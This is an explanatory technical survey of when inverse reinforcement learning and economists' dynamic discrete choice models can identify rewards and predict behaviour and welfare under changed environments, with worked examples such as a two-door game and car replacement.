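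Researchers sometimes predict how one group would behave with another group's payoffs. This works if they swap all the payoffs and both groups face the same transition law, because each group would then behave like the other. Swapping only some of the payoffs fails because the prediction then depends on how the researcher divided them up. One example is a study that gives dentists in underserved areas the entry costs of dentists elsewhere but leaves their other payoffs unchanged.

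### Adding and removing options

Predictions still hold after an action is removed if the remaining actions lead to the same states as before. The extra terms from potential shaping cancel along any path, including those that remain. In some models, removing an action also removes states, such as the state of having been in the market last period. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that predictions still hold in these models if the previous action is the only part of the state that the chooser controls.

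Choices that involve a new option are harder to predict. Suppose the builder adds a middle button that opens one of the two doors at random, and the observer knows that the press itself gives no reward. Under the true reward, the middle button is worth 0.45 and the person presses it 31% of the time. Under the rival reward, it is worth 0 and the person presses it 22% of the time. Knowing the new payoff exactly doesn't help, because the observer can learn from the records only how the old buttons compare with each other, not how the new one compares with them.

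The prediction works if the observer instead knows that pressing the middle button is as pleasant as the *average* of pressing the other two. Its payoff is then 0 under the true reward and 0.45 under the rival, and both rewards give a prediction of 31%. In general, the new action's payoff must be a weighted average of existing payoffs, plus any known amount. In the simplest case, its transitions must be the same weighted average of existing transitions. Economists predicting demand for a new product similarly need its attributes to be a combination of those of products already on sale.

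### New transition laws and discount factors

Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, and Norets and Tang, also proved that behaviour under a new transition law is generally not identified. When only the transition law changes, the test reduces to the condition A_a = Ã_a, which few changes of interest meet. A change in the discount factor has to meet the same condition. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki simulated a change in the transitions that a firm's own choices control, and found that the usual assumptions about costs led to predictions in the wrong direction.

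An important exception is a change in something the firm can't control, such as demand. Profits may depend on demand, and a researcher can often estimate how from prices and sales. If demand becomes more volatile, the researcher knows both the old and new streams of profits, and the effect is again like adding a known amount. In the simulated market, all three rewards gave the same prediction for such a change. Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that most published studies of new transition laws are of this type, including work on supermarket prices and on demand for concrete. The predictions in these studies are identified, provided that the unknown costs don't depend on demand.

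Machine-learning theorists have sought a stronger guarantee that covers every possible reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) consider whether a reward learned from unlimited behaviour in one environment must have the same optimal decision rules as the true reward in another. The guarantee is trivial when only the starting states change, because the best rule doesn't depend on where one begins. They prove that no guarantee is possible when the transition law or discount factor changes, under any of the standard models of how behaviour relates to reward.

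Predictions can fail when the discount factor changes, because potential shaping moves payoffs through time at a fixed exchange rate. At β = 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth 0.9 now, so a reward function that gives 1 next period and one that gives 0.9 now fit the records equally well. If β changes to 0.5, the later payoff is worth only 0.5 now, and the two reward functions are no longer equivalent. The only exception is an environment in which actions don't affect the next state, since no one there has to choose between a payoff now and one later.

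For the transition law, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward depend on the state the agent reaches. Potential shaping is then harmless, as Ng and colleagues found, but another ambiguity remains because behaviour depends only on the average reward over the possible next states. Their example is a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to go straight right, up and right, or down and right, and the other directions work similarly. One reward might give 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. Another might give −1 for going straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed for leftward moves. Under both, trying to go right gives an average reward of 1, and trying to go up gives 0. If the grid stops being slippery,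 the diagonal moves never happen, so the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

This ambiguity also explains why Skalse and Abate rule out every change of transition law, while the economists' test allows a few. Suppose people decide on cloudy mornings whether to take an umbrella, and rain later in the day becomes more likely. Taking an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. If the payoff depends only on the morning and the choice, as in the economists' models, people will carry umbrellas as often as before. If the payoff depends on whether it then rains, we can infer only its average at the old odds from the records, so we can't say what people will do at the new ones.

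There is no guarantee that a small change in the environment will do little harm. Skalse and Abate presumed in 2023 that it would, but their 2024 paper proves that, however small the change, rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well can be a distance of 1 apart in the new environment. That is the maximum on their scale, which starts at 0 and reflects how much one could lose by optimising the wrong reward.

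For example, suppose the left button in the two-door game develops a fault and opens room B once in a hundred presses. Under the true reward, the person still presses left 71% of the time. But the original records also fit a person who gets 200 in room A and loses 179.1 by pressing left. The fault reduces what this person gains from pressing left by an average of 0.9 × 0.01 × 200 = 1.8, so they now press left only 29% of the time.

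Few people have payoffs like that, and the theorem is less alarming if we also assume a limit on the size of the payoffs. Even weak assumptions can narrow a prediction. In *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues show how to compute the range of answers that the data and assumptions allow. If we assume only that the person doesn't dislike room A or the left button, and is indifferent to room B and the right button, we can predict that they will press left between 29% and 71% of the time after the doors are swapped.

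### Predicting welfare

Governments usually want to know whether a policy makes people better off, and by how much. In these models, the effect on a person's welfare is the value of their state after the change minus its value before. A model that predicts behaviour correctly can still get this difference wrong.

Shaping a reward with a potential h lowers the value of each state s by h(s). If the rewards still differ by the same potential after the environment changes, h(s) cancels when we subtract the old value from the new one, so all the rewards give the same change in welfare. This happens when the change adds known amounts to the reward or removes options. More generally, if the change leaves the payoffs and transitions of at least one action unchanged in every state, then whenever its effect on behaviour is identified, its effect on welfare is too.

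Doubling every payoff is different because it also doubles the potential. Suppose someone in the two-door game also gets 1 for pressing either button, perhaps because they enjoy being in the hall. They behave exactly like the original person before and after the doubling, but doubling raises the value of the game by 1.71 for them and by 0.71 for the original person. Similarly, if we move people to a different starting state, we can predict what they will do there, but we can't learn from the records whether they would rather have started somewhere else.

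The same problem arises when choices have no future consequences. *Discrete Choice under Congestion* (2026) describes a personal characteristic that makes every option better by the same amount. This benefit doesn't affect what people choose, so no record of their choices could reveal it, but a policy that changed the characteristic would affect their welfare.

An observer can compare the values of different decision rules in the old environment. Even the trivial estimator log π(a | s) is enough for this, though it is useless for predicting the effect of a new transition law. In the hall, it gives −0.34 for always pressing left and an average of −0.79 for tossing a coin. The true values are 0.9 and 0.45. Each estimate is too low by 1.24, the value of being in the hall, so the difference of 0.45 is correct. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement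 Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the difference is correct for any two decision rules, as long as both face the original transition law and discount factor.

Van der Laan and colleagues also account for limited data. An observer might estimate the choice probabilities with a neural network, but its errors would carry over into the estimated values and make the usual margins of error wrong. They add a correction that cancels the main effect of these errors, which gives valid confidence intervals without assuming a simple formula for the reward. One application is estimating what someone would lose if a platform withdrew an option or a hospital offered fewer treatments. The method could also give a narrow confidence interval for the value of log π in a *new* environment, but we would learn little about the true reward from it, because more data can't distinguish between rewards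 that fit equally well.

The table lists these results for an observer who has unlimited records from one environment, knows its transition law and discount factor, and models the noise correctly. The last column compares the true reward with a rival reward.

| Change | Do all fitting rewards agree about behaviour? | Do they agree about the effect on welfare? | Left presses in the two-door game (true / rival) |
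|---|---|---|---|
| New starting states | Yes | No | 71% / 71% |
| Known amount added to payoffs | Yes | Yes | 80% / 80% (bonus of 0.5) |
| All payoffs multiplied by the same number | Yes | No | 86% / 86% (doubled) |
| Some payoffs multiplied | Only in special cases | No | 86% / 71% (room A doubled) |
| One group given all of another's payoffs | Only if their transition laws match in the relevant way | No | – |
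| Option removed, the others unaffected | Yes | Yes | 71% / 71% (middle button removed again) |
| Option added | Only if it combines existing options | Only if it combines existing options | 49% / 55% (middle button paying nothing) |
| New odds for an outside condition with a known effect on payoffs | Yes | Yes | – |
| New transition law otherwise | Rarely | Rarely | 29% / 71% (doors swapped) |
| New discount factor | Rarely | Rarely | 62% / 71% (β = 0.5) |

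## What extra assumptions or observations pin the reward down?

Behaviour in one environment leaves one number per state of the reward function undetermined, and most predictions about a new transition law depend on those numbers. An analyst can determine them by making an assumption about the reward or by observing the same person under a second transition law or discount factor. Economists have mostly relied on assumptions, while machine-learning theorists have recently done more with second environments.

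### Assuming the payoff of one action

An *anchor action* is an action whose reward the analyst takes as known in every state. In Rust's study of bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other common choices, such as doing nothing, keeping the status quo or taking an outside option, usually with a payoff of zero. *Deep PQR* (2020), which brought the idea into IRL, gives the example of a firm that doesn't enter a market and so earns nothing from it.

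Call the anchor J and its known reward g(s). Applying the formula for the reward from choice probabilities to this one action, with τ = 1, and rearranging gives

V(s) = g(s) − log π(J | s) + β Σ p(s′ | s, J) V(s′)

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that this is a Bellman equation without a maximum, with −log π(J | s) added to the reward. It gives one linear equation per state, and these equations have exactly one solution. Once we know V, the original formula gives the reward of every other action.

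Suppose an analyst knows that replacing a car has a payoff of −1 whatever the old car's condition (5 for a year with a sound car, less the price of 6). On the old roads, the softmax owner replaces 85% of worn cars and 0.25% of sound ones. Replacement leads to the same future from either state, so a sound car is worth more than a worn one by the difference between the logs of these frequencies, about 5.8. Solving the equation gives values of 44.8 for a sound car and 38.9 for a worn one, and the formula then gives the correct payoffs for keeping them, 5 and 2 respectively.

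Now suppose that the analyst instead treats keeping the car as "doing nothing" and sets its payoff to zero in both states.

| | True reward | Reward if keeping is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a sound car | 5 | 0 |
| Keep a worn car | 2 | 0 |
| Replace a sound car | −1 | −6 |
| Replace a worn car | −1 | 9.8 |
| Worn cars replaced, old roads | 85% | 85% |
| Worn cars replaced, salted roads | 30% | 99.5% |

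The wrong anchor fits the old records perfectly but gets the direction of the change wrong. It leaves out the owner's preference for driving a car in good condition, so the model can explain replacement only as a pleasure in itself, worth 9.8 each time. On salted roads a new car wears out sooner, so the model counts this nonexistent pleasure more often.

A mistaken anchor is harmless if it is wrong by the same amount in every state. For example, setting the payoff of replacement to 0 in both states, when it is really −1, just adds 1 to every payoff. An anchor does harm when it gets the differences between states wrong, and assuming zero everywhere also assumes that there are no such differences.

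For prediction under a new transition law, the anchor is a substantive claim about the world, and no record from the old environment could disprove it. The lecture note calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction". This is right in the sense that the anchor only selects one of the rewards that fit, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains.

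van der Laan and colleagues allow a more general version, in which the analyst fixes the average reward across actions in each state. Setting this average to zero is mathematically convenient, but there is usually no reason to believe it. In the two-door game, each room offers only one thing to do, so an average of zero means that neither room pays anything, and the model makes the same mistake about the swapped doors as the rival reward did.

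Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013), in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, found this problem in published research on market entry. Most of the studies they list set the scrap value to zero, and others set the fixed cost to zero. Yet a hotel chain that closes a hotel can sell the land. If land prices start to follow a different pattern, the entry cost, fixed cost and scrap value may all change, and the prediction depends on how the analyst separated them. For industries where firms are often sold, they suggest using sale prices to supply the missing information, as in the farmland study.

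Without such data, an analyst can assume less and accept a range of answers. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026), a later version of their paper on partial identification, applies this approach to an earlier comparison of three export subsidies. Das, Roberts and Tybout (2007) found that subsidising export revenue gave the highest net return and subsidising the cost of starting to export gave the lowest. They assumed, among other things, that fixed costs and scrap values were zero. Their ranking still holds under some weaker assumptions, but only if scrap values are the same in every state. If scrap values can vary, subsidising the cost of starting to export might be the best of the three.

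### Assuming a form for the reward

Another common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. Subtracting the formula for one action from the formula for another then removes both the reward and the value of the present state:

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = β Σ [p(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, b)] V(s′)

Choices now give direct evidence about the values of the states they lead to. In the two-door game, the buttons must have equal payoffs, so the observed 0.9 must come from the rooms. Room A is worth 1 more than room B, and the model correctly predicts 29% after the swap. The same reasoning would wrongly predict 29% for someone who actually liked the left button.

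Unlike an anchor, this assumption can conflict with the data. Each state has only one unknown but an equation for every pair of actions, so there may be no solution. In the car example, a sound car and its replacement wear out at the same rate, so the right-hand side is zero, and an owner with a state-only reward would replace half of their sound cars. The owners in the data replace one in 400, because replacing a car costs money.

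Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward, if one fits at all, is unique up to a constant if and only if values that are equal in all states are the only ones that make the right-hand side zero for every state and pair of actions. Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine gave a similar theorem in 2018 for *adversarial IRL*, a method best known for its transfer experiments, which trains a reward against a network that tries to tell the expert's behaviour from an imitator's. Their theorem requires a state-only reward and deterministic transitions. The method scores each observed move from s to s′ using a potential at the state actually reached. When an action always leads to the same place, that potential can match the value in the formula above. When the next state is random, the formula contains an average over the possible next states, whereas the method uses the potential at only the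 one that was reached.

Cao and colleagues also find a gap in the theorem. It requires a chain of links between every pair of states, where two states are linked if some common state can lead to either. But if the person has only one available action, their behaviour reveals nothing, however well linked the states are. Cao and colleagues repair the result and extend it to random transitions, provided that each state has as many actions with genuinely different effects as it has possible next states.

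Knowing the reward's *functional form* can also be enough. Suppose an analyst of the car owner assumes only that a replacement costs the same whatever car it replaces, much as Rust did for bus engines. This rules out every potential except a constant one, so the records from the old roads determine the reward up to a constant. If the assumption is false, the records still determine a reward, but the wrong one. For example, if a scrapyard pays 1 for worn cars, the analyst will infer the reward of an owner with no scrapyard and predict that a worn car will be kept on salted roads, although the real owner's best rule is to replace it.

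### Watching the same person in two environments

After the doors swap, the person presses left 29% of the time, which gives a second equation:

before: (left button − right button) + 0.9 × (room A − room B) = 0.9

after: (left button − right button) − 0.9 × (room A − room B) = −0.9

Adding the two equations shows that the buttons have equal payoffs, so room A is worth 1 more than room B. Neither fact is an assumption about what people care about. Changing the discount factor also works. At β = 0.5, the person presses left 62% of the time, so 0.5 replaces both 0.9s in the second equation, and the solution is the same.

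In general, each environment gives a formula for the same reward, with its own choice probabilities and its own unknown values. Equating the two formulas gives

[V₁(s) − β₁ Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) V₁(s′)] − [V₂(s) − β₂ Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′)] = log π₂(a | s) − log π₁(a | s)

There is one such equation for each state and action, which makes |S||A| equations in 2|S| unknowns. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that the reward is unique up to a constant if the two environments differ enough, in a sense that was hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a calculation. Let F_a and G_a be the tables of transition probabilities under action a in the two environments. Put the block

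[ I − β₁F_a   I − β₂G_a ]

for each action underneath the last. The reward is unique up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The *rank* is the number of equations that are really independent of one another. It can't reach 2|S|, because adding a constant to every payoff never changes behaviour. In the language of shaping, the condition means that a constant is the only change to the reward that is invisible in both environments.

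The car has two states, so the rank must be 3, and it is 3 for the old and salted roads. Before the salting, the original owner and the one with the scrapyard both replace 85% of worn cars. Afterwards, the original owner replaces 30% and the one with the scrapyard replaces 42%. Rolland and colleagues also checked a grid of 100 squares where an agent sometimes slips to a neighbouring square. Two different slip rates were enough to recover the reward up to a constant, as were two different discount factors with the same slip rate.

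Some rewards stay ambiguous however many environments we observe. This happens when part of the state evolves regardless of what anyone does. People can't change the weather, for example, so their general enjoyment of sunny days never shows up in their choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that the rank condition always fails in such cases, which are common in economics, where firms face demand and productivity shocks they can't control.

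Even so, the records may be enough to predict behaviour in a third environment. Rolland and colleagues give a rank test for this too. The prediction is safe exactly when observing the person in the third environment would add no information about the reward. In the two-door game, we still can't tell from records before and after the swap whether the person enjoys pressing buttons in general, but this doesn't affect our predictions for any other arrangement of the doors.

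Rolland and colleagues applied the test to a standard model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. With 400 states, uniqueness would need a rank of 799. They used two environments, in which the random variation in productivity had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. These gave a rank of only 552, but the test showed that they were enough to predict behaviour at a standard deviation of 0.6. When the researchers also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and investment), the data determined all three weights.

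### Nearly identical environments

A tiny difference between two environments can raise the rank of the system of equations. Cao and colleagues had already warned that estimates would be unstable if the system was close to losing rank. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how severe this problem can be.

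Their example has two states and two actions. The reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and β = 0.9. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 75%, whatever the person does. In the second, the probability is 25%, except that one action in state 0 raises it very slightly. Since actions have almost no effect on the next state, the person chooses more or less at random in both environments. The rank condition holds as long as the slight effect isn't exactly zero.

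The exact negative of the true reward gives −1 in state 1. Someone with this reward would also choose at random in the first environment and almost at random in the second, so it fits the first set of records perfectly and the second almost perfectly. An analyst with a finite number of observations could easily infer it instead of the true reward. Then the person moves to a third environment, where they can stay in state 1 as long as they like or leave it for one period at a time. The best choice there is to stay under the true reward, but to leave at every opportunity under its negative. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour put the loss from using the negative at about 4.81. For scale, without noise in the choices, staying would be worth 9.5 on average over the two starting states, and leaving would be worth 5.

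One proposal is to measure how different two environments are by the angles between their sets of invisible changes, the changes to the reward that don't affect behaviour. Each environment's set is a flat space through the origin. With two states it is a plane. All such planes contain the line of constant changes, so any two are joined along that line, like the covers of a book at the spine. The rank condition tests only whether the two planes differ, while the *principal angles* also measure how far apart they are.

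The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions at right angles to those already chosen. The first angle is always zero because the two spaces share the constants, so identification depends on the second. The second angle is about 22 degrees for the old and salted roads. In the example with the negative reward, it is less than half a degree if the one effective action shifts the odds by a single percentage point.

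Suppose an analyst finds a reward under which the observed behaviour in both environments is at most ε̂ short of optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that in *any* new environment with the same states and actions, acting on this reward loses at most

ε̂ / [c × sin²(θ₂/2)]

where θ₂ is the second principal angle and c depends on the noise, the discount factor and the range of possible rewards. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound four times as large. With the same c, the bound would be about 3,500 times looser for the half-degree pair than for the two kinds of road.

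One environment could not provide this guarantee, but it is a worst-case result with enormous constants. For softmax behaviour with β = 0.9, τ = 1 and payoffs between −1 and 1, one of the factors is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that a useful bound would need an extremely small ε̂. In practice, the result suggests preferring data from environments that differ more. In a supporting simulation, they recovered rewards from two agents on a windy grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, then tested the rewards under a south wind and on a calm grid with the controls switched round. When the winds were stronger, the two training environments differed more and the rewards transferred better.

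They also have a result for a single environment, which at first looks incompatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that even a tiny change of transition law can ruin a reward that fits. Acting on the learned reward in a new environment loses at most

(2/η) × max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²(θ_max) }

Here η and σ are constants like c, θ_max is the *largest* principal angle between the old and new environments, and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards the analyst considers possible. If the environment changes only slightly, θ_max is small, so the second term is also small unless D is large.

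The two results are consistent because D rules out extreme payoffs, such as the 200 for room A in the faulty-button example, while Skalse and Abate set no such limit relative to the noise. Even with that limit, the guarantee allows some loss. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2023 that, without restrictions on the form of the reward, a single environment can never guarantee exact transfer to all nearby environments.

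### Choosing what to observe

An analyst who can change the environment can choose which variations to observe. According to Cao and colleagues, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh proved in 2016 that a learner who observes someone in suitably chosen environments can recover a reward that depends only on the state, up to scale and an added constant, even if the person always takes the best action. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues study how to choose these environments when each demonstration is expensive. For example, a robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or a surface's friction, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

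The algorithm starts with a fixed list of environments and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. In a warm-up phase, it requests demonstrations in each environment and estimates the weights. It then calculates how much small changes in the weights would alter behaviour in each environment. An environment is informative about a change only if behaviour there would shift noticeably. The algorithm makes each later request in the environment that would add the most to what earlier demonstrations have shown, and it updates its estimate after every round.

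After the warm-up, the worst loss across the listed environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. The length of the list affects the warm-up but not this rate. For an environment that isn't on the list, the loss has a second term that more demonstrations can't reduce. This term comes from parts of the reward that affect behaviour there but in none of the listed environments.

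Villin and colleagues tried the method on sets of 100 random mazes, in which an agent looks for one of three goals. Choosing mazes actively took 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that taking them in turn reached with 100. This result came from a version with no warm-up, which the theorem doesn't cover. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked off every goal. An agent that wanders at random in such a maze shows that it has no preference among the squares it can reach.

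In a second experiment, they learned rewards from 100 demonstrations in sets of ten artificial environments, then tested them in 1,000 new ones. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, for sets whose environments differed evenly from each other and for sets where some environments were much more distinctive than others.

| What the learner used | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
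|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen actively, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, environments chosen actively after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied behaviour, one environment only | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Most of the benefit in the first column comes from using several environments, and selecting them carefully adds little. In the last two rows, a reward inferred from one environment did worse in new environments than behaviour copied from one, contrary to the usual argument for inferring rewards. The environments are small simulated worlds in which the model of the chooser is exactly right, so human irrationality doesn't explain the failure.

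### When payoffs depend on other people

A firm's profit from entering a market depends on whether its rivals enter too. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, show that this creates a second ambiguity. When the firm chooses, it knows only how likely its rivals are to enter, so its choices depend on its average profit across what they might do. A market that is very profitable without a rival and unprofitable with one can therefore lead to the same choices as a market that is moderately profitable either way.

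A new transition law doesn't remove this ambiguity, because the firm is still averaging over the same behaviour by its rivals. A change in the rivals' behaviour doesn't generally remove the original ambiguity, because today's actions still lead to the same future states. If the payoff can depend on rivals in any way at all, the analyst needs at least two transition laws and a number of different patterns of rival behaviour equal to

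(MB − 1)/(M − 1), rounded up

where M is the number of states and B is the number of combinations of rival actions. With ten states and three rivals who are each in or out of the market, B is 8 and the analyst needs nine patterns. If each rival's effect on profit simply adds to the others', five are enough, and a single transition law can then suffice if there are more patterns still.

Here too, satisfying a rank condition may help very little. Rivals who enter with probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 count as three patterns, but the differences are too small to be much use. Liu and Lin calculate that if rival behaviour varies a tenth as much, estimating the effect of one rival takes about 100 times as much data, and estimating an effect that arises only when two rivals are present together takes about 10,000 times as much.

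One study looked at American Airlines' decisions about which routes to fly, with Southwest as the rival. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 combinations of route and quarter, so the data had little variation to learn from. Even the best-measured effect of Southwest on American's payoffs had a margin of uncertainty about six times as wide as the whole range of American's observed behaviour. Narrowing it to that range would take about 35 times as much data.

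### Reforms and experiments as second environments

Economists can seldom rearrange a market at will, but governments change the rules and researchers run experiments. Rolland and colleagues note that records of one person adapting to a changing environment serve the same purpose as records of two people in different environments. They add that economic environments change constantly. A reform can therefore help pin down the reward, as swapping the doors did, if it changes the right thing.

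Many reforms don't help pin the reward down. For example, every reward that fits the old records predicts the same response to a grant of a known amount, so observing the response can test the model but can't distinguish between those rewards. Liu and Lin make the same point about games, where a subsidy may change how rivals behave but does not provide a second transition law. A more informative reform would change what today's choices lead to, such as how long a subsidy lasts or how quickly a licence expires.

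The method also assumes that the reward stays the same when the environment changes, and that people have understood the new environment and adjusted to it. Liu and Lin warn that the method can't rely on arbitrary differences between markets or periods, because payoffs may differ too. A randomised experiment helps by putting similar people in different environments at the same time.

The data can sometimes show that an assumption is wrong. Cao and colleagues' theorem allows that no single reward may fit both sets of behaviour. In the car example, salting the roads makes a sound car and its replacement wear out faster by the same amount, so if the reward is unchanged, owners should still replace 0.25% of their sound cars. If that figure rose to 5%, either something other than the roads would have changed or the model of the owner would be wrong.

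## What if the assumed model of the chooser is wrong?

To infer a reward, an analyst has to know how people choose actions based on what they want. The methods in the last section assume that people follow the softmax rule and know where their actions lead, and that the analyst knows how patient they are. Real people break all of these assumptions. Random mistakes do little harm, because the softmax rule allows for them, but many mistakes are systematic. If a smoker wants to quit but lights a cigarette every morning, an analyst using the softmax rule will conclude that the smoker wants to smoke.

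### A person who always chooses badly

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which is any procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner covers all of the person's skills, biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. Suppose someone in the two-door game presses left every time, and so always reaches room A. At least five explanations fit:

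| How the person chooses | What has a payoff | Button pressed after the doors are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best action | Room A, +1 | Right |
| Picks the worst action | Room A, −1 | Right |
| Presses left whatever the payoffs | Nothing | Left |
| Picks the action that pays most immediately | Left button, +1 | Left |
| Picks the action that pays least immediately | Left button, −1 | Left |

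In the last section, a second environment was enough to separate a liking for the room from a liking for the button, but it helps less here. If the person presses the right-hand button after the swap, the last three explanations fail unless they are modified, while the first two still fit. No other environment would separate those two either, because picking the worst action for one reward is the same as picking the best action for its negative.

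Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it regardless of the reward. So if we assume nothing about the planner, observing behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

This matters for a machine that must choose a door for the person. If each room's reward could be anything from −1 to 1, the machine could lose up to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 by choosing the wrong door. It could lose up to 0.9 by tossing a coin, and more by following any other rule. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general result from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the machine does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

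Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the first explanation is no simpler than the others, if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Such a program needs only a short addition to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The last three explanations come close to this minimum, since we can write them down directly from a list of what the person does. The second explanation only adds two minus signs to the first, so the two are almost the same length. A realistic account of a person, with all the biases we would recognise, should be longer than any of the degenerate explanations.

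That last step is open to doubt. If people really do have something like goals and a way of pursuing them, the shortest program for their behaviour might work by computing both. The realistic account would then be about as short as the degenerate ones. But the person who hates room A and always chooses badly would still be only two minus signs away, so simplicity alone can't settle even whether someone likes or dislikes what they choose. (The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and a contrived language can make any explanation the shortest. The argument therefore applies only to "reasonable" languages, which nobody has managed to define.)

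Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that we can't get from observation. People already seem to share some, since we often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Even a weak assumption lets us infer something about the reward. If we assume only that people press the better button more often than the worse one, the person in the hall must prefer what the left button leads to, or the button itself.

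### Which errors are harmless?

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate work out exactly how wrong an analyst's model can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. Let f be the analyst's model, which gives the behaviour expected for each reward, and let g be the way the person really chooses. If the true reward is R, the analyst sees g(R) and looks for a reward R̂ that satisfies

f(R̂) = g(R)

The model f is *robust* to g if every R̂ found in this way is equivalent to R. The full definition also requires that f and g differ, that f would give an equivalent reward if it were correct, and that g never produces behaviour impossible under f.

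Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires R̂ and R to have the same best decision rules in the original environment. The stricter one requires them to rank *all* decision rules in the same order. The table gives the results for three common models of the chooser. The "Boltzmann" model is the early Bayesian one, which applies softmax to the ordinary Bellman values. The maximum-entropy model uses the soft Bellman equation.

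| Analyst's model | Errors that still give the right best rules | Errors that still give the right ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often | Wrong temperature only |
| Maximum entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Wrong temperature only |

The optimal-choice model is fragile because it assumes that the actions people take are exactly the best actions. If someone is indifferent between two buttons but always presses the left one out of habit, the analyst will conclude that the left button is better. With the Boltzmann model, the analyst can identify the best action in each state as long as people choose it most often. If people pick the better button 60% of the time, however much better it is, the analyst will get the size of the difference wrong but will still know which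 button is better.

An analyst who confuses the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models can even get the best rule wrong. Suppose the left button leads to a room with one snack worth 1, and the right button leads to a room where the person can pick one of three snacks worth 0.5 each. Someone who expects their tastes to vary from day to day values having a choice, so under the soft Bellman equation the right room is worth 0.5 + log 3 = 1.6 to them, and they press right 63% of the time. An analyst using the Boltzmann model would infer that the best rule is to go right, but the best rule in the ordinary sense is to go left, because the snack there is worth more.

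A wrong temperature is harmless by these standards because it only rescales the reward. The original person presses left 71% of the time, which at τ = 1 means that room A is worth 1 more than room B. An analyst who assumed τ = 2 would estimate the difference as 2 but find the same best rule. The analyst's forecasts of behavior can still be wrong. If the builder adds a bonus of 0.5 for pressing left, the person will press left 80% of the time, but the analyst would predict 76%.

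Errors about the discount factor or the transition law are much worse. Potential shaping doesn't affect behaviour under any of the three models here, and Skalse and Abate prove that no such model is robust to an error in the discount factor, however small, unless actions have no effect on the next state. A similar result holds for the transition law when the reward may depend on the state reached.

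For example, suppose the person's discount factor is 0.9 but the analyst thinks it is 0.95. One reward that fits the records under the analyst's assumption gives 20 for room A and −18.1 for pressing left, which makes the left button worth −18.1 + 0.95 × 20 = 0.9. At the true discount factor, the left button is worth −18.1 + 0.9 × 20 = −0.1, so a machine that optimised this reward would go to room B. Skalse and Abate were surprised that this error is so serious, since researchers tend to choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and often can't check it afterwards.

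### How far off can the inferred reward be?

These theorems treat two rewards as either equivalent or not, so they don't distinguish a slightly wrong reward from a completely wrong one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace equivalence with a distance. Measuring that distance by the difference in each payoff would be misleading. Multiplying every payoff by a thousand produces a large difference, even though the reward still ranks decision rules in the same order. Changing a reward's only nonzero payoff from 0.01 to −0.01 produces a tiny difference but reverses the ranking.

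Their distance avoids both problems. It removes the parts of each reward that don't affect the ranking, such as potential shaping, and rescales what remains to a length of 1. The distance is half the straight-line distance between the two results. It is 0 if the rewards rank all decision rules identically and 1 if they rank them in exactly opposite orders. A model is *ε-robust* to an error if the inferred reward is never further than ε from the true one.

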